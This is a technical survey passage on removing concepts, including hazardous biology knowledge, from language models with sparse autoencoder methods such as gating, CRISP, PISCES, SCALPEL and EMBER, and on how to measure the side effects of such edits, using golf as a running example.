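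The results on hazardous biology were much better than before. The first two columns give accuracy on questions that the unedited Gemma 2 2B answered correctly with the options in every order, and the last gives a rating of conversation quality.

| Method | Hazardous biology | MMLU subjects | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100% | 100% | 7.36 |
| Clamping, as in Farrell and colleagues | 59.22% | 99.03% | 7.33 |
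| RMU | 50.00% | 99.47% | 7.21 |
| DSG | 29.64% | 99.34% | 7.78 |

For each method, the table shows the setting with the lowest hazardous-biology accuracy among those that kept at least 99 percent of the model's original MMLU accuracy. Guessing would give 25 percent accuracy. Choosing settings by the same scores the table reports makes all the results somewhat optimistic. The MMLU questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so they are weak evidence of whether the model could still answer ordinary biology questions.

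The gate explains much of the improvement. Without it, clamps stronger than −100 on the same features also removed the hazardous knowledge but lowered MMLU accuracy. In another test, Muhamed and colleagues used no contrastive data. They took 20 features whose descriptions in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, matched "Biology". With a gate at 60 percent, these features still beat RMU and ungated clamping. The test involved some tuning, because they found that threshold by trying several, but it suggests that a good gate can make up for fairly crude feature selection.

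### Training the model to suppress the features

Clamping and gating both happen while the model runs, so anyone who has the weights can switch them off. Ashuach and colleagues designed CRISP to make the change permanent. It trains a small set of added weights (LoRA) to minimise a sum of three losses:

loss = α · L_unlearn + β · L_retain + γ · L_coherence

The first is the average activation of the selected features on the target text, plus a multiple of the average activation of all features. The second is the squared distance between the new and original states on the matched text. The third is the same squared distance, measured in the final layer on 20 harmless sentences about the target domain, and is meant to keep the model's writing fluent.

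Ashuach and colleagues compared CRISP with RMU and with ELM, which trains the model to respond to the target concept as it would to a harmless alternative. The "related" column gives accuracy on ordinary biology or computer science questions. Another language model rated the text from 0 to 2 for fluency and for staying on the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other five measures, with hazardous accuracy reversed so that higher is better.

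| Test and model | Method | Overall | Hazardous | Related | MMLU | Fluency | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Llama 3.1 8B | Unedited | 56.60 | 68.29 | 76.81 | 61.15 | 1.24 | 1.77 |
| | ELM | 33.93 | 41.44 | 62.17 | 55.31 | 0.25 | 1.24 |
| | RMU | 52.51 | 34.54 | 67.75 | 59.50 | 0.56 | 1.58 |
| | CRISP | 60.10 | 30.93 | 74.13 | 60.28 | 0.77 | 1.58 |
| Biology, Gemma 2 2B | Unedited | 54.37 | 55.26 | 55.27 | 46.30 | 1.07 | 1.78 |
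| | ELM | 22.13 | 27.80 | 40.54 | 35.80 | 0.14 | 1.20 |
| | RMU | 51.91 | 27.79 | 48.77 | 42.77 | 0.76 | 1.63 |
| | CRISP | 56.70 | 29.67 | 54.45 | 46.33 | 0.92 | 1.63 |
| Cybersecurity, Llama 3.1 8B | Unedited | 61.32 | 40.95 | 54.00 | 61.15 | 1.27 | 1.43 |
| | ELM | 58.91 | 30.78 | 53.00 | 58.56 | 0.99 | 1.40 |
| | RMU | 52.47 | 33.70 | 55.00 | 61.15 | 0.68 | 1.23 |
| | CRISP | 61.74 | 29.38 | 53.00 | 58.86 | 1.14 | 1.49 |
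| Cybersecurity, Gemma 2 2B | Unedited | 52.57 | 33.90 | 39.00 | 46.30 | 1.05 | 1.46 |
| | ELM | 43.33 | 28.87 | 29.00 | 38.71 | 0.76 | 1.36 |
| | RMU | 44.79 | 28.67 | 36.00 | 44.79 | 0.64 | 1.23 |
| | CRISP | 49.02 | 27.26 | 38.00 | 46.26 | 0.81 | 1.28 |

CRISP has the best overall score of the three methods in every block. Its clearest advantage is on ordinary biology, where it lost less than 3 points in Llama, while RMU lost 9 and ELM almost 15. But RMU and ELM removed slightly more hazardous biology from Gemma, RMU did better on related questions and MMLU in the Llama cybersecurity test, and ELM stayed closer to the concept in the Gemma cybersecurity test. CRISP also reduced fluency in every test, by more than a third for biology in Llama.

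The overall score can rank an unedited model above an edited one. For biology in Llama, the unedited model scored 56.60 and RMU scored 52.51, although RMU halved accuracy on the hazardous questions. In the Gemma cybersecurity test, CRISP also scored below the unedited model. The ranking of the methods changed with the subject. When the target was *Harry Potter*, RMU beat CRISP overall in Llama, 58.02 to 53.81, but lost to it in Gemma, 41.59 to 49.30.

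Another weakness of the training target is that the loss falls when the SAE's encoder stops detecting the features, whether training has removed the knowledge or only moved it into directions the encoder doesn't capture. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that residual information may persist in distributed representations.

### Editing the weights

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, change the weights without any training. Their method, PISCES, relies on the fact that the output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron:

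MLP(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j and vⱼ is the vector it writes. An SAE trained on these outputs can also decompose each vⱼ, which shows which neurons write golf. PISCES edits them in four steps:

1. Find features whose decoder directions promote or suppress words about the concept, and check them by hand.
2. For each feature, find its highest activation on any neuron's vector.
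3. Select the vectors that reach a chosen share of that maximum.
4. In those vectors, set the feature to a negative multiple of the maximum, then replace the vector with the SAE's reconstruction.

The last step reintroduces the reconstruction error, this time in the weights. Gur-Arieh and colleagues limit the damage by editing only the vectors in which a feature is strong.

The evaluation covered eleven concepts, including golf, and used open questions instead of multiple choice. It also included a relearning test, which fine-tuned the edited model on text about the concept after deleting any passage that contained an answer. Improvement on the questions after this fine-tuning suggests that the knowledge was still in the model. All figures are percentages of the unedited model's score.

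| Model | Method | Concept | Similar topics | MMLU | Concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

In Llama, RMU and PISCES are practically tied before relearning, but PISCES is clearly better afterward. In Gemma, PISCES also preserves more knowledge of similar topics. MEMIT, an older method that edits individual facts, regains about as little as PISCES after relearning in Gemma (52.1 percent), but it keeps only 38 percent of the accuracy on similar topics.

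Golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland were among the concepts that worked best, because the SAEs had clear features for them. Uranium was a weak case. Across the eleven concepts, accuracy after removal was lower where the features matched the concept more closely (a correlation of −0.72). MMLU scores were lower where more features were removed (−0.64), probably because each edit adds reconstruction error. Eleven concepts is a small sample, but both correlations are in the expected direction.

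### Training an SAE on the contrast

All these methods use SAEs whose training took no account of the concept. In September 2026, Zehavi and colleagues argued that this is a poor starting point for narrow targets. Suppose the model's state is a sum of uncorrelated components, one per concept, and Eⱼ is the average squared length of component j. If the SAE captures a share Cⱼ of it, and its errors on different components are also uncorrelated, the reconstruction loss is:

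Σⱼ Eⱼ (1 − Cⱼ)

Capturing 10 percent more of a large component reduces the loss far more than capturing 10 percent more of a small one. In a Qwen model, the three largest directions of variation in the background text had 329 times the variance of the three largest left in the target text after removing the background directions. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because removing the background directions also removes any part of the target that lies along them.

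Their method, SCALPEL, adds the contrast to the SAE's own training. The targets are invented authors from TOFU, a benchmark for making models forget fictional people. The researchers wrote many variants of each author's facts using paraphrases, templates and translation into other languages and back. For every token, they then add this loss:

−log [ A⁺ / (A⁺ + A⁻) ]

A⁺ grows as the token's feature activations become more similar to those of other tokens about the same author, and A⁻ grows as they become more similar to those of background tokens. The loss is lowest when an author's tokens share features that the background doesn't use. SCALPEL also divides the dictionary into common and target parts, and only features from the target part can be included in the mask.

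In the Qwen model, a standard SAE's five best features for an author were on average 1.9 times as active on that author as on the background. This ratio rose to 4.0 with the contrastive loss and to 24.5 with the divided dictionary. The next table gives the best margin each method reached while the researchers tuned its settings. The margin is the average probability of correct answers about other authors minus that for the target authors.

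| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
| Contrastive SAE | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.518 |
| SCALPEL, divided dictionary | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| Gradient Difference | 0.509 | 0.517 | 0.527 |
| RMU | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.524 |

Removing features works much better with contrastive training than with the standard SAE, and as well as RMU and Gradient Difference. Gradient Difference fine-tunes the model to do worse on the target and better on everything else. The divided dictionary does not increase the margin, even though its features were six times as selective in Qwen.

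Selectivity does limit how much the edit changes other text. If every selected feature has a target mean at least s times its background mean, and the edit subtracts α times each feature's contribution, then:

average change on the background ≤ (α / s) × (sum of the features' target means)

The bound holds because a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths. With s = 12.7, the threshold for the best contrastive SAE in Qwen, the average change is at most about 8 percent of α times the sum. The bound covers only the average size of the change, so a single background token could still change a lot. A small change could also have a large effect on the output.

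The disadvantage is that each new set of targets needs its own trained SAE, whereas a public SAE can be used for any concept. Also, because the variants keep every name and date unchanged to preserve the facts, a feature that activates only on the author's name could satisfy the contrastive loss. A golf feature that activates on the word "golf" has the same problem.

### What survives removal

A concept can survive in features that the selection missed. If the mask contained only the general golf feature, for example, knowledge of putting might remain. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that their method can erase only what the SAE has captured as features. An average score can hide this remaining knowledge, so the researcher should report accuracy separately for putting, equipment, rules and players.

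Knowledge can also remain in the weights. Clamping, DSG and SCALPEL don't change the weights, and Zehavi and colleagues describe their edit as a filter rather than certified deletion. Relearning shows that even methods that do change the weights leave much of the knowledge in place. After PISCES, Gemma kept 14.3 percent of its original accuracy on the concepts, and fine-tuning on text without the answers raised that to 51.5 percent.

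Muhamed and colleagues used a harsher relearning test for DSG, fine-tuning on the hazardous-biology test questions themselves for ten epochs (passes through the data). The RMU model quickly recovered and eventually did better than a normal model after the same fine-tuning. Accuracy rose slowly when DSG was active only while the model answered. When DSG was active only during fine-tuning, accuracy fell to chance and stayed there for about six epochs. Using DSG at both stages extended the protection through the seventh. Because the model trained on the answers, this test can't distinguish recovered knowledge from newly learned knowledge.

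Removing features can reduce a model's ability to answer questions about a text more than its ability to reproduce the text word for word. After DSG removed the *Harry Potter* books from a model fine-tuned on them, the model's score on questions about the books fell by 94.7 percent, but its score for reproducing their text fell by 44.7 percent.

Part of what remains may be in the token embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token before its first layer. The embedding of "birdie" can carry information about golf that an edit to the MLP layers doesn't change. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, June 2026) introduced EMBER, which splits the embeddings into shared directions and subtracts those linked to the concept. It edits only the embeddings of tokens that appear in text about the concept and not in neutral text, at most 0.14 percent of the vocabulary per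 concept.

The experiments covered 18 concepts. Used alone, EMBER lowered Gemma 2 2B's multiple-choice accuracy to 49.4 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. Adding noise to the same embeddings lowered accuracy only to 62.2 percent, so the particular directions matter. The next table shows the results of adding EMBER to other methods.

| Model and method | Concept, multiple choice | Concept, open questions | Similar topics, open questions |
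|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, CRISP | 32.9% | 2.1% | 41.9% |
| Gemma, CRISP + EMBER | 29.2% | 10.1% | 69.1% |
| Gemma, RMU | 43.4% | 7.3% | 46.0% |
| Gemma, RMU + EMBER | 29.9% | 12.0% | 63.8% |
| Llama, CRISP | 36.9% | 4.8% | 43.4% |
| Llama, CRISP + EMBER | 26.9% | 10.8% | 56.0% |

The results depend heavily on the format of the questions. With CRISP alone, the Llama model could produce almost none of the answers but still recognised some of them in a list. Adding EMBER brought multiple-choice accuracy close to chance, but accuracy on open questions about the concept rose in all three comparisons, and accuracy on similar topics rose much more. Suslik and colleagues tuned every method on multiple-choice questions, and CRISP and RMU could probably use gentler settings once EMBER had modified the embeddings. Gentler settings would spare similar topics but leave more of the concept.

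The clearest benefit of EMBER was in relearning. Suslik and colleagues report that adding it to either RMU or CRISP reduced accuracy after relearning by 31 to 33 percent in Llama and 16 to 24 percent in Gemma. With their best combination, Llama's accuracy after relearning was 35 percent, compared with 70 to 76 percent for earlier methods. That combination also uses a different method for the MLP layers, so the embeddings account for only part of the improvement.

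## Measuring side effects on other outputs

Removing a model's golf features is not much use if the model can no longer write about tennis either. To check for such side effects, the researcher compares the edited model with the original on a series of tests, starting with topics close to golf and moving to less related ones.

| Test | Golf example | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts | New reports on tennis and football | KL divergence |
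| Near subjects | Lawn care, Scottish towns, "iron" as a metal | KL divergence, questions |
| Unrelated text | Recipes, contracts, weather reports | KL divergence, loss added |
| General ability | School and university subjects (MMLU) | Accuracy |
| Fluency | Text that the model writes itself | Ratings |

The matched prompts have to be new, because the features were selected for being inactive on the original ones. Most damage is likely to affect text close to the concept, so a study that tests only unrelated text and MMLU can easily miss it.

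### KL divergence, loss added and accuracy

KL divergence measures how much the edit changes the model's predictions. If p is the original model's probability for each possible next token t and q is the edited model's, it is:

KL(p‖q) = Σₜ p(t) ln [ p(t) / q(t) ]

The KL divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions and positive otherwise. Suppose the original model gives "point", "set" and "game" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as the next word after "She steadied her serve on the final", and the edited model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The KL divergence is then 0.109 + 0 − 0.069 = 0.04. The researcher averages this value over all the tokens in a set of prompts.

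Loss added is ln p − ln q for only the token that actually comes next, again averaged over the text. In the example, the difference is 0.18 if the next word is "point" and −0.69 if it is "game".

If the text followed the original model's probabilities exactly, the average loss added would equal the KL divergence. Real text doesn't, so the two can differ. Suppose the next word is really "point" in 50 percent of such sentences, "set" in 30 percent and "game" in 20 percent. The edited model then predicts the text better than the original, and the loss added is −0.05, although the KL divergence is still 0.04. Average loss added can also miss large changes that help on some tokens and hurt on others. KL divergence detects these changes but doesn't show whether they are harmful, because a shift in probability from "sofa" to "couch" counts as much as an equally large shift towards a wrong fact.

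An edit can also damage the text a model writes even when the average KL divergence is small. If the edited model puts 2 percent of its probability on nonsense at every token and otherwise keeps the original proportions, the KL divergence is only 0.02. But when the model writes its own text, it will produce a nonsense word about once every 50 tokens, and each one can make the text after it worse. The same average could also come from a KL divergence of 2 at one token in a hundred and no change elsewhere, so the highest values are worth reporting too.

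Accuracy on questions is easier to interpret. Farrell and colleagues kept only questions that the model first answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. A model guessing independently each time would pass this filter on about one question in 280 trillion, so a later drop in accuracy is very unlikely to come from lucky guesses going wrong. The filter doesn't exclude questions that the model can answer from clues in the options. Because it keeps the questions the model answers most reliably, an edit can also weaken the model's knowledge considerably before any of those answers change. The test also leaves out anything the model knew only in part.

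None of these measures requires the model to write more than a word or two, so they can miss damage to longer text. CRISP's biology edit in Llama, for example, lowered MMLU accuracy by less than a percentage point but reduced fluency by more than a third. The researcher should have both models write longer texts on golf, tennis and unrelated subjects, and have people or another language model rate them without knowing which model wrote which.

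### Specificity ratios

Specificity is often reported as a ratio, the effect on the concept divided by the side effect. Suppose removing the golf features gives these average KL divergences:

| Prompts | KL divergence | Golf effect divided by this effect |
|---|---|---|
| Golf | 0.80 | |
| Other sports | 0.10 | 8 |
| Unrelated text | 0.02 | 40 |

Both ratios describe the same edit, but the 8 is more informative because the study aimed to separate golf from other sports. A golf mask is unlikely to affect recipes anyway, so the higher ratio of 40 is less impressive than it sounds.

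A high ratio can also come from an edit that does almost nothing. For small edits, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the edit's size on every kind of text. Making a small edit smaller therefore reduces the golf effect and the side effects by about the same factor, so the ratio hardly changes. An edit with a KL divergence of 0.008 on golf and 0.0002 on unrelated text also has a ratio of 40, but the model would write about golf much as before. Such a ratio is also unstable, because an error of 0.0001 in the smaller number could change it to 27 or 80.

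With stronger edits, the effect on golf eventually levels off while the side effects continue to grow, so the ratio tends to fall. This makes it easy to compare two methods unfairly:

| Method and strength | Golf | Other sports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weak | 0.10 | 0.005 | 20 |
| A, strong | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 |
| B, weak | 0.10 | 0.004 | 25 |
| B, strong | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 |

At equal effect on golf, B is more specific than A at both strengths. But a study that tested only A's weak setting and B's strong one would find A more specific, 20 to 8. The researcher should therefore run each method at several strengths and compare side effects where the effects on golf are equal, just as masks for different concepts must be matched on effect before they are compared.

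KL divergence alone isn't enough for matching the golf effect, because an edit that turns golf reports into gibberish also produces a very large KL divergence. Matching the accuracy lost on golf questions as well is safer.

### SCR and TPP

Instead of measuring side effects on the model's output, Karvonen and colleagues measured them on linear probes. Their spurious correlation removal test (SCR) starts with short biographies of professors and nurses. They train a probe to tell the professions apart using only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely partly on gender. They then set the features most strongly linked to gender to zero and test the probe on a balanced set of biographies:

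SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 65 to 83 percent and a probe trained on profession alone reaches 95 percent, the score is 18/30, or 0.6. If the removal also destroys information about profession, accuracy can fall, which makes the score negative.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several related concepts, each with its own probe. Removing each concept's features in turn gives a matrix of results. In this invented example, each value is the fall in a probe's accuracy, in percentage points:

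| Features removed | Golf probe | Tennis probe | Football probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| Tennis | 3 | 24 | 8 |
| Football | 1 | 10 | 27 |

The diagonal cells show the intended effects, and the other cells show the side effects. Golf separates well from tennis and football, but those two share some features.

The 2024 formula for turning the matrix into one score has a problem. If Aⱼ is the original accuracy of probe j and Aᵢⱼ is its accuracy after removing the features for concept i, the formula is:

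TPP = max over i = j of (Aᵢⱼ − Aⱼ) − max over i ≠ j of (Aᵢⱼ − Aⱼ)

A fall in accuracy is negative here, so the score for this matrix is −24 − (−1) = −23 points, although a good result is supposed to be high. The maxima also pick the smallest intended effect and the smallest side effect, so the 10-point loss on tennis has no influence. The 2025 paper on *SAEBench* describes the score in words. It should be high when removing a concept's features mainly damages that concept's probe and leaves the others alone. Measuring falls in accuracy and averaging over the cells gives a score that fits this description:

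TPP = mean over i = j of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) − mean over i ≠ j of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ)

For the example, this is 27 − 4.2 = 22.8 points. It is still worth reporting the largest side effect next to it.

Both tests set features to zero instead of steering with them. *SAEBench* describes this as stricter, because steering a few important features can change the model's behaviour, while zeroing removes a concept completely only if the researcher has found all of its features.

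On Gemma 2 2B, Karvonen and colleagues removed up to 50 features and found that two newer SAE designs, TopK and JumpReLU, scored better than the standard one on both SCR and TPP. SCR scores were highest for SAEs with 20 to 100 active features per token. On average, both scores rose as SAE training progressed, as expected of a useful measure. Having another language model discard features that seemed irrelevant made little difference to how the SAEs compared (correlations of 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP).

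A later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), was much less favourable. Chanin ran the SAEBench tests five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. With 50 features removed, the average TPP score was 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 before the difference could be distinguished from seed noise. Chanin also trained four SAEs on another layer of the same model. TPP scores fell during training for all four when the test removed 50 features or more, and SCR scores fell for two of them even when it removed the usual 10. This contradicts the earlier result. The different SAEs and layer may explain why, but a test that depends so much on such details is hard to trust.

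Chanin then used artificial data with 16,384 known features. An SAE that contained the true directions of the 4,096 most frequent features, and activated them perfectly, scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 10 features removed, TPP had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well an SAE recovered the true directions. Chanin recommends against using either test to evaluate SAEs.

This criticism is about ranking SAEs. A researcher can still use the matrix to check one golf mask, preferably with the model's own outputs in the cells, because both tests apply their probes directly to the SAE's output and don't involve the rest of the model.

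RAVEL, the SAEBench test of whether an edit can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for the city, does use the model's own completions. Across Chanin's five runs, the standard deviation of the combined score was only 0.2 percent of the mean. But this score averages how often the intended change succeeds and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. The researcher should therefore look at the two parts separately.

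### Removing one language at a time

Languages are a good subject for a matrix of this kind because translations provide almost perfectly matched prompts. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used sentences translated into ten languages. They scored each feature by its mean activation on one language minus the average of its means on the other nine:

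νᵢ = (mean of fᵢ on the language) − (average of its means on the other languages)

One feature in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B has a mean activation of 16.5 on Chinese, 4.7 on Japanese, 2.5 on Korean, 2.0 on Thai and less than 1 on each of the other languages. Its score for Chinese is 15.4. The difference from Japanese alone is 11.8, so averaging over the other languages makes the feature look somewhat more specific to Chinese than it is.

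To remove a feature, Deng and colleagues subtracted everything in the model's state that lies along its decoder direction:

x′ = x − (dᵢ · x) dᵢ

This method removes more than zero ablation, which subtracts only fᵢdᵢ. If the golf feature has an activation of 6 and overlapping features contribute another 2 units along its direction, zero ablation subtracts 6 and this method subtracts 8. This method also changes the state at tokens where the feature is inactive.

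Removing the top two features for each language raised the loss much more on text in that language than on text in the others, although the size of the effect varied greatly between layers. Removing the French features hardly changed the loss on Japanese text in any layer, but it raised the loss on Spanish text considerably in some of them. An average over all the other languages would have hidden this difference between Japanese and Spanish.

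The cause was that the second-ranked French feature in layers 7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15 was also one of the top two Spanish features. The score did not reflect this overlap because it pools the other nine languages. Pooling several near concepts in a matched set causes the same problem.

In some layers, removing both French features increased the loss on French text by more than the sum of their separate effects. On Spanish and Japanese, the joint effect about equaled the sum. Each feature probably makes up for some of the other's absence in French, so testing features one at a time would underestimate how specific the whole mask is to French.

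Another of their experiments shows why mixed text needs its own test. When a French or Korean noun followed a Spanish sentence opening, the Spanish features became more active on the noun and the features for its own language became less active. Removing the Spanish features would probably affect such nouns too. The equivalent for golf is a sentence like "She gave up tennis for golf at forty", which belongs in neither the target set nor the matched set.

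### Controls

Even a large effect on golf with small side effects might have nothing to do with the selected features. Three controls help to rule this out. Suppose they give the following KL divergences:

| Edit | Golf | Other sports | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf mask | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Random features, average of 20 draws | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Difference-of-means direction | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
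| SAE reconstruction, nothing removed | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The random features should match the golf features in number and in how often and how strongly they activate on the golf prompts. Features drawn from the whole dictionary would be a poor control, because most of them are inactive on any given prompt and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. In the table, removing random features has about a seventh of the golf mask's effect on golf, so most of that effect depends on which features the researcher chose.

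This control is worth running even if the features look convincing. Chanin cites a study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random-feature baselines matched trained SAEs on several tests, including one that edited the model's behaviour. Clamping also needs a random-direction control, and a simple way to add one is to shuffle the SAE's decoder directions among the features, as Chanin did in one control on artificial data.

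The difference-of-means direction is the average state on golf prompts minus the average state on matched prompts. It is a dense direction, meaning that it isn't limited to a few features, and finding it doesn't require an SAE at all. By the SAE's own equation, it equals:

Σᵢ (mean fᵢ on golf − mean fᵢ on matched) dᵢ + (mean ε on golf − mean ε on matched)

The dense direction includes every feature that is even slightly more active on one side of the contrastive prompt set, which adds noise. But it also includes golf information in the SAE's reconstruction error, which no set of features can reach. The researcher removes this direction, adjusts the strength until the removal affects golf as much as the mask does, and compares the side effects. If removing the dense direction does no more damage than the mask, the SAE has not improved the removal, although it may still help to explain it.

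The plain direction is a serious competitor. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on it in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* by keeping only the features that differ most between the two sets, plus the reconstruction error. They steered Llama 3.1 8B on six concepts, such as sycophancy and refusal, with 50 prompts each. The best of four filter sizes beat the plain direction on five concepts, with a success rate of 26 percent against 16 percent on sycophancy, for example. With the filter fixed at 5,000 features, however, it did better on three concepts and worse on three. The main comparison measures successful steering, not side effects, so it doesn't show whether filtering makes an edit more specific.

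In the last row of the table, the SAE's reconstruction alone changes the predictions on unrelated text more than ten times as much as the golf mask does. Researchers who pass the reconstruction on to the next layer without restoring the error term should therefore compare the edited model with the model running on the unedited reconstruction, as well as with the original model.

Reports on SAEs often describe this damage as "loss recovered", which *SAEBench* defines as:

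(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the original model's loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss with the whole state at that layer set to zero. Zeroing the state raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If H is 2.5 and H₀ is 12, a reconstruction that adds 0.1 to the loss still recovers 99 percent. That 0.1 could be larger than the side effect under study.

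### Overlapping decoder directions

Even if every feature in the mask is about golf, removing them also shifts the state along any overlapping decoder directions, including those of features unrelated to golf.

With zero ablation, this happens only at tokens where a golf feature is active, so the edit doesn't affect a tennis report that never activates one. Interference mainly affects what else the model represents at golf tokens, such as the grammar of the sentence or a tennis player who took up golf, and later tokens that draw on those representations. Edits at every token, like the one in the language study, cause interference in all text.

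Some overlap between feature directions is unavoidable, because the Welch bound limits how close to right angles many directions can be in a small space. For an SAE with 65,536 features in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional state, each feature's squared cosine similarities with all the others must add up to at least 27.4 on average. The typical similarity can still be as small as 0.02, in which case removing an activation of 6 would shift the state by only about 0.12 along most of the other 65,535 directions.

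Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, worked out how such overlaps could affect the output. They assume that the state is an exact sum of n feature directions of length one, that the model reads each feature's strength by taking the dot product with its direction, and that the output depends on these readings through a matrix A. Then they change one feature by δ and compare the model's output probabilities Ŷ with the probabilities Y that it would produce if no feature interfered with another. Averaged over all features:

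average of E‖Y − Ŷ‖² ≤ ½‖A‖² · E‖(G − I)Z‖² + ½‖A‖² · δ²(n − 1)μ

Z holds the true strengths of the features, G holds the dot products between all pairs of directions, and I is what G would be if the directions were all at right angles. ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, and μ is the average squared dot product between two different directions. The error is at most the interference that existed before the edit plus a term caused by the edit. That term grows with the square of the edit's size and with the total squared overlap between the edited feature and all the others.

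The bound shows what the error depends on, but it can be far too loose to predict the error's size. The squared distance between two sets of probabilities is never more than 2, but for the SAE above, with ‖A‖ and δ both equal to 1, the edit's part of the bound alone is at least 13.7. The assumption about reading features is also pessimistic, since a threshold like the one in an SAE's encoder would filter out many small overlaps.

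To reduce the overlaps, Miller and colleagues added a penalty to the SAE's training loss:

‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖ + λ Σᵢ<ⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ)²

The penalty was calculated on 1,024 random features at each step to save computation. After the SAE was trained on mathematics problems, its decoder was fixed and the SAE was inserted into Gemma 2 2B, which was then fine-tuned around it. The method therefore produces a different language model and can't remove interference from an existing one.

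They tested it by swapping first names. In each SAE they found 12 features for male names, then took 30 word problems about men. While the model solved a problem, they switched off the feature for the name in it and added the feature for another name, making 3,960 swaps in total. The new name appeared in 62.2 percent of the solutions without the penalty and in 74.9 percent with the strongest penalty. The model solved about as many problems either way.

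To show how much else changed, the table gives the share of the original solution that reappears, in the same order, in the edited one. It also gives a measure of how much the two solutions differ in the features they activate, where 0 means no difference.

| Penalty λ | Share of text preserved | Difference in features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 0.000001 | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 0.00001 | 0.730 | 0.235 |
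| 0.0001 | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The overlap between directions fell steadily as the penalty increased, but side effects were larger with the two weaker penalties than with none, and slightly smaller with the strongest. The clear benefit of the penalty was that swaps worked more often. Changing a name in a word problem does not change the correct answer, so this is a fairly easy test of whether the rest of the model's reasoning is unaffected.

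### Cosine-scored SAEs

The encoder can cause side effects too. An ordinary encoder computes wᵢ · x, which doubles if the state x doubles in length without changing direction. Many models rescale x to a standard length before each layer uses it, so its original length has little effect on the layer's computation. A feature that mostly detects long vectors is active on many kinds of text, so removing it along with a concept's other features can damage outputs on text unrelated to the concept.

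Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replaced this calculation in June 2026. Their encoder starts from the cosine similarity between x and wᵢ and lets training decide how much the length should count:

c · ‖x‖ᵖ · cos(x, wᵢ) + aᵢ

The constants c and p are learned. If p is 1, the length counts fully, as in an ordinary SAE, and if p is 0, it doesn't count at all. The learned p was about 0.26 when all features shared one value, and averaged 0.08 when each feature had its own.

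They compared the two kinds of SAE, each with 65,536 features, on a middle layer of Qwen3-8B. Both explained 77 percent of the variance in the model's state, and their reconstructions preserved its predictions equally well. Then they used probes to select features for a concept, removed the top ones, and divided the change in the concept's own logits by the change in the other logits.

| Features removed | Standard SAE | Cosine-scored SAE |
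|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 4.7 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 13.9 |
| 500 | 1.4 | 21.8 |

Comparing these specificity ratios is fair only if the two SAEs have similar effects on the concept. With two features removed, the effects calculated from the ratios and side effects differed, at about 0.016 for the standard SAE and 0.006 for the cosine-scored one. With 500 features removed, the effects were much closer, at 0.44 and 0.37, while the side effects were 0.30 and 0.017. The 500-feature result is good evidence that the cosine-scored SAE allows cleaner removal of large sets of features. It also shows that two SAEs can reconstruct the state equally well and still differ greatly in side effects.

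Naihin and Stambler attribute the difference to features that track vector length. The standard SAE had features with no counterpart in the cosine-scored SAE, and 86 percent of those features' activations were on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors.

But they found no such difference for obvious concepts. They repeated the removal for Python code and French text, this time ranking features by their mean activation on prompts with the concept minus their mean on prompts without it. Both SAEs had a top feature that was strongly active on the concept and inactive elsewhere. Removing up to ten of either SAE's features had almost no effect on other prompts.

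This second test ranks features contrastively, while the table's results come from features selected with probes, so the selection method may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results. Golf is probably also an obvious concept in this sense. A researcher who removes a handful of contrastively selected golf features may gain little from a cosine-scored SAE, but one who masks hundreds of features has good reason to try it.
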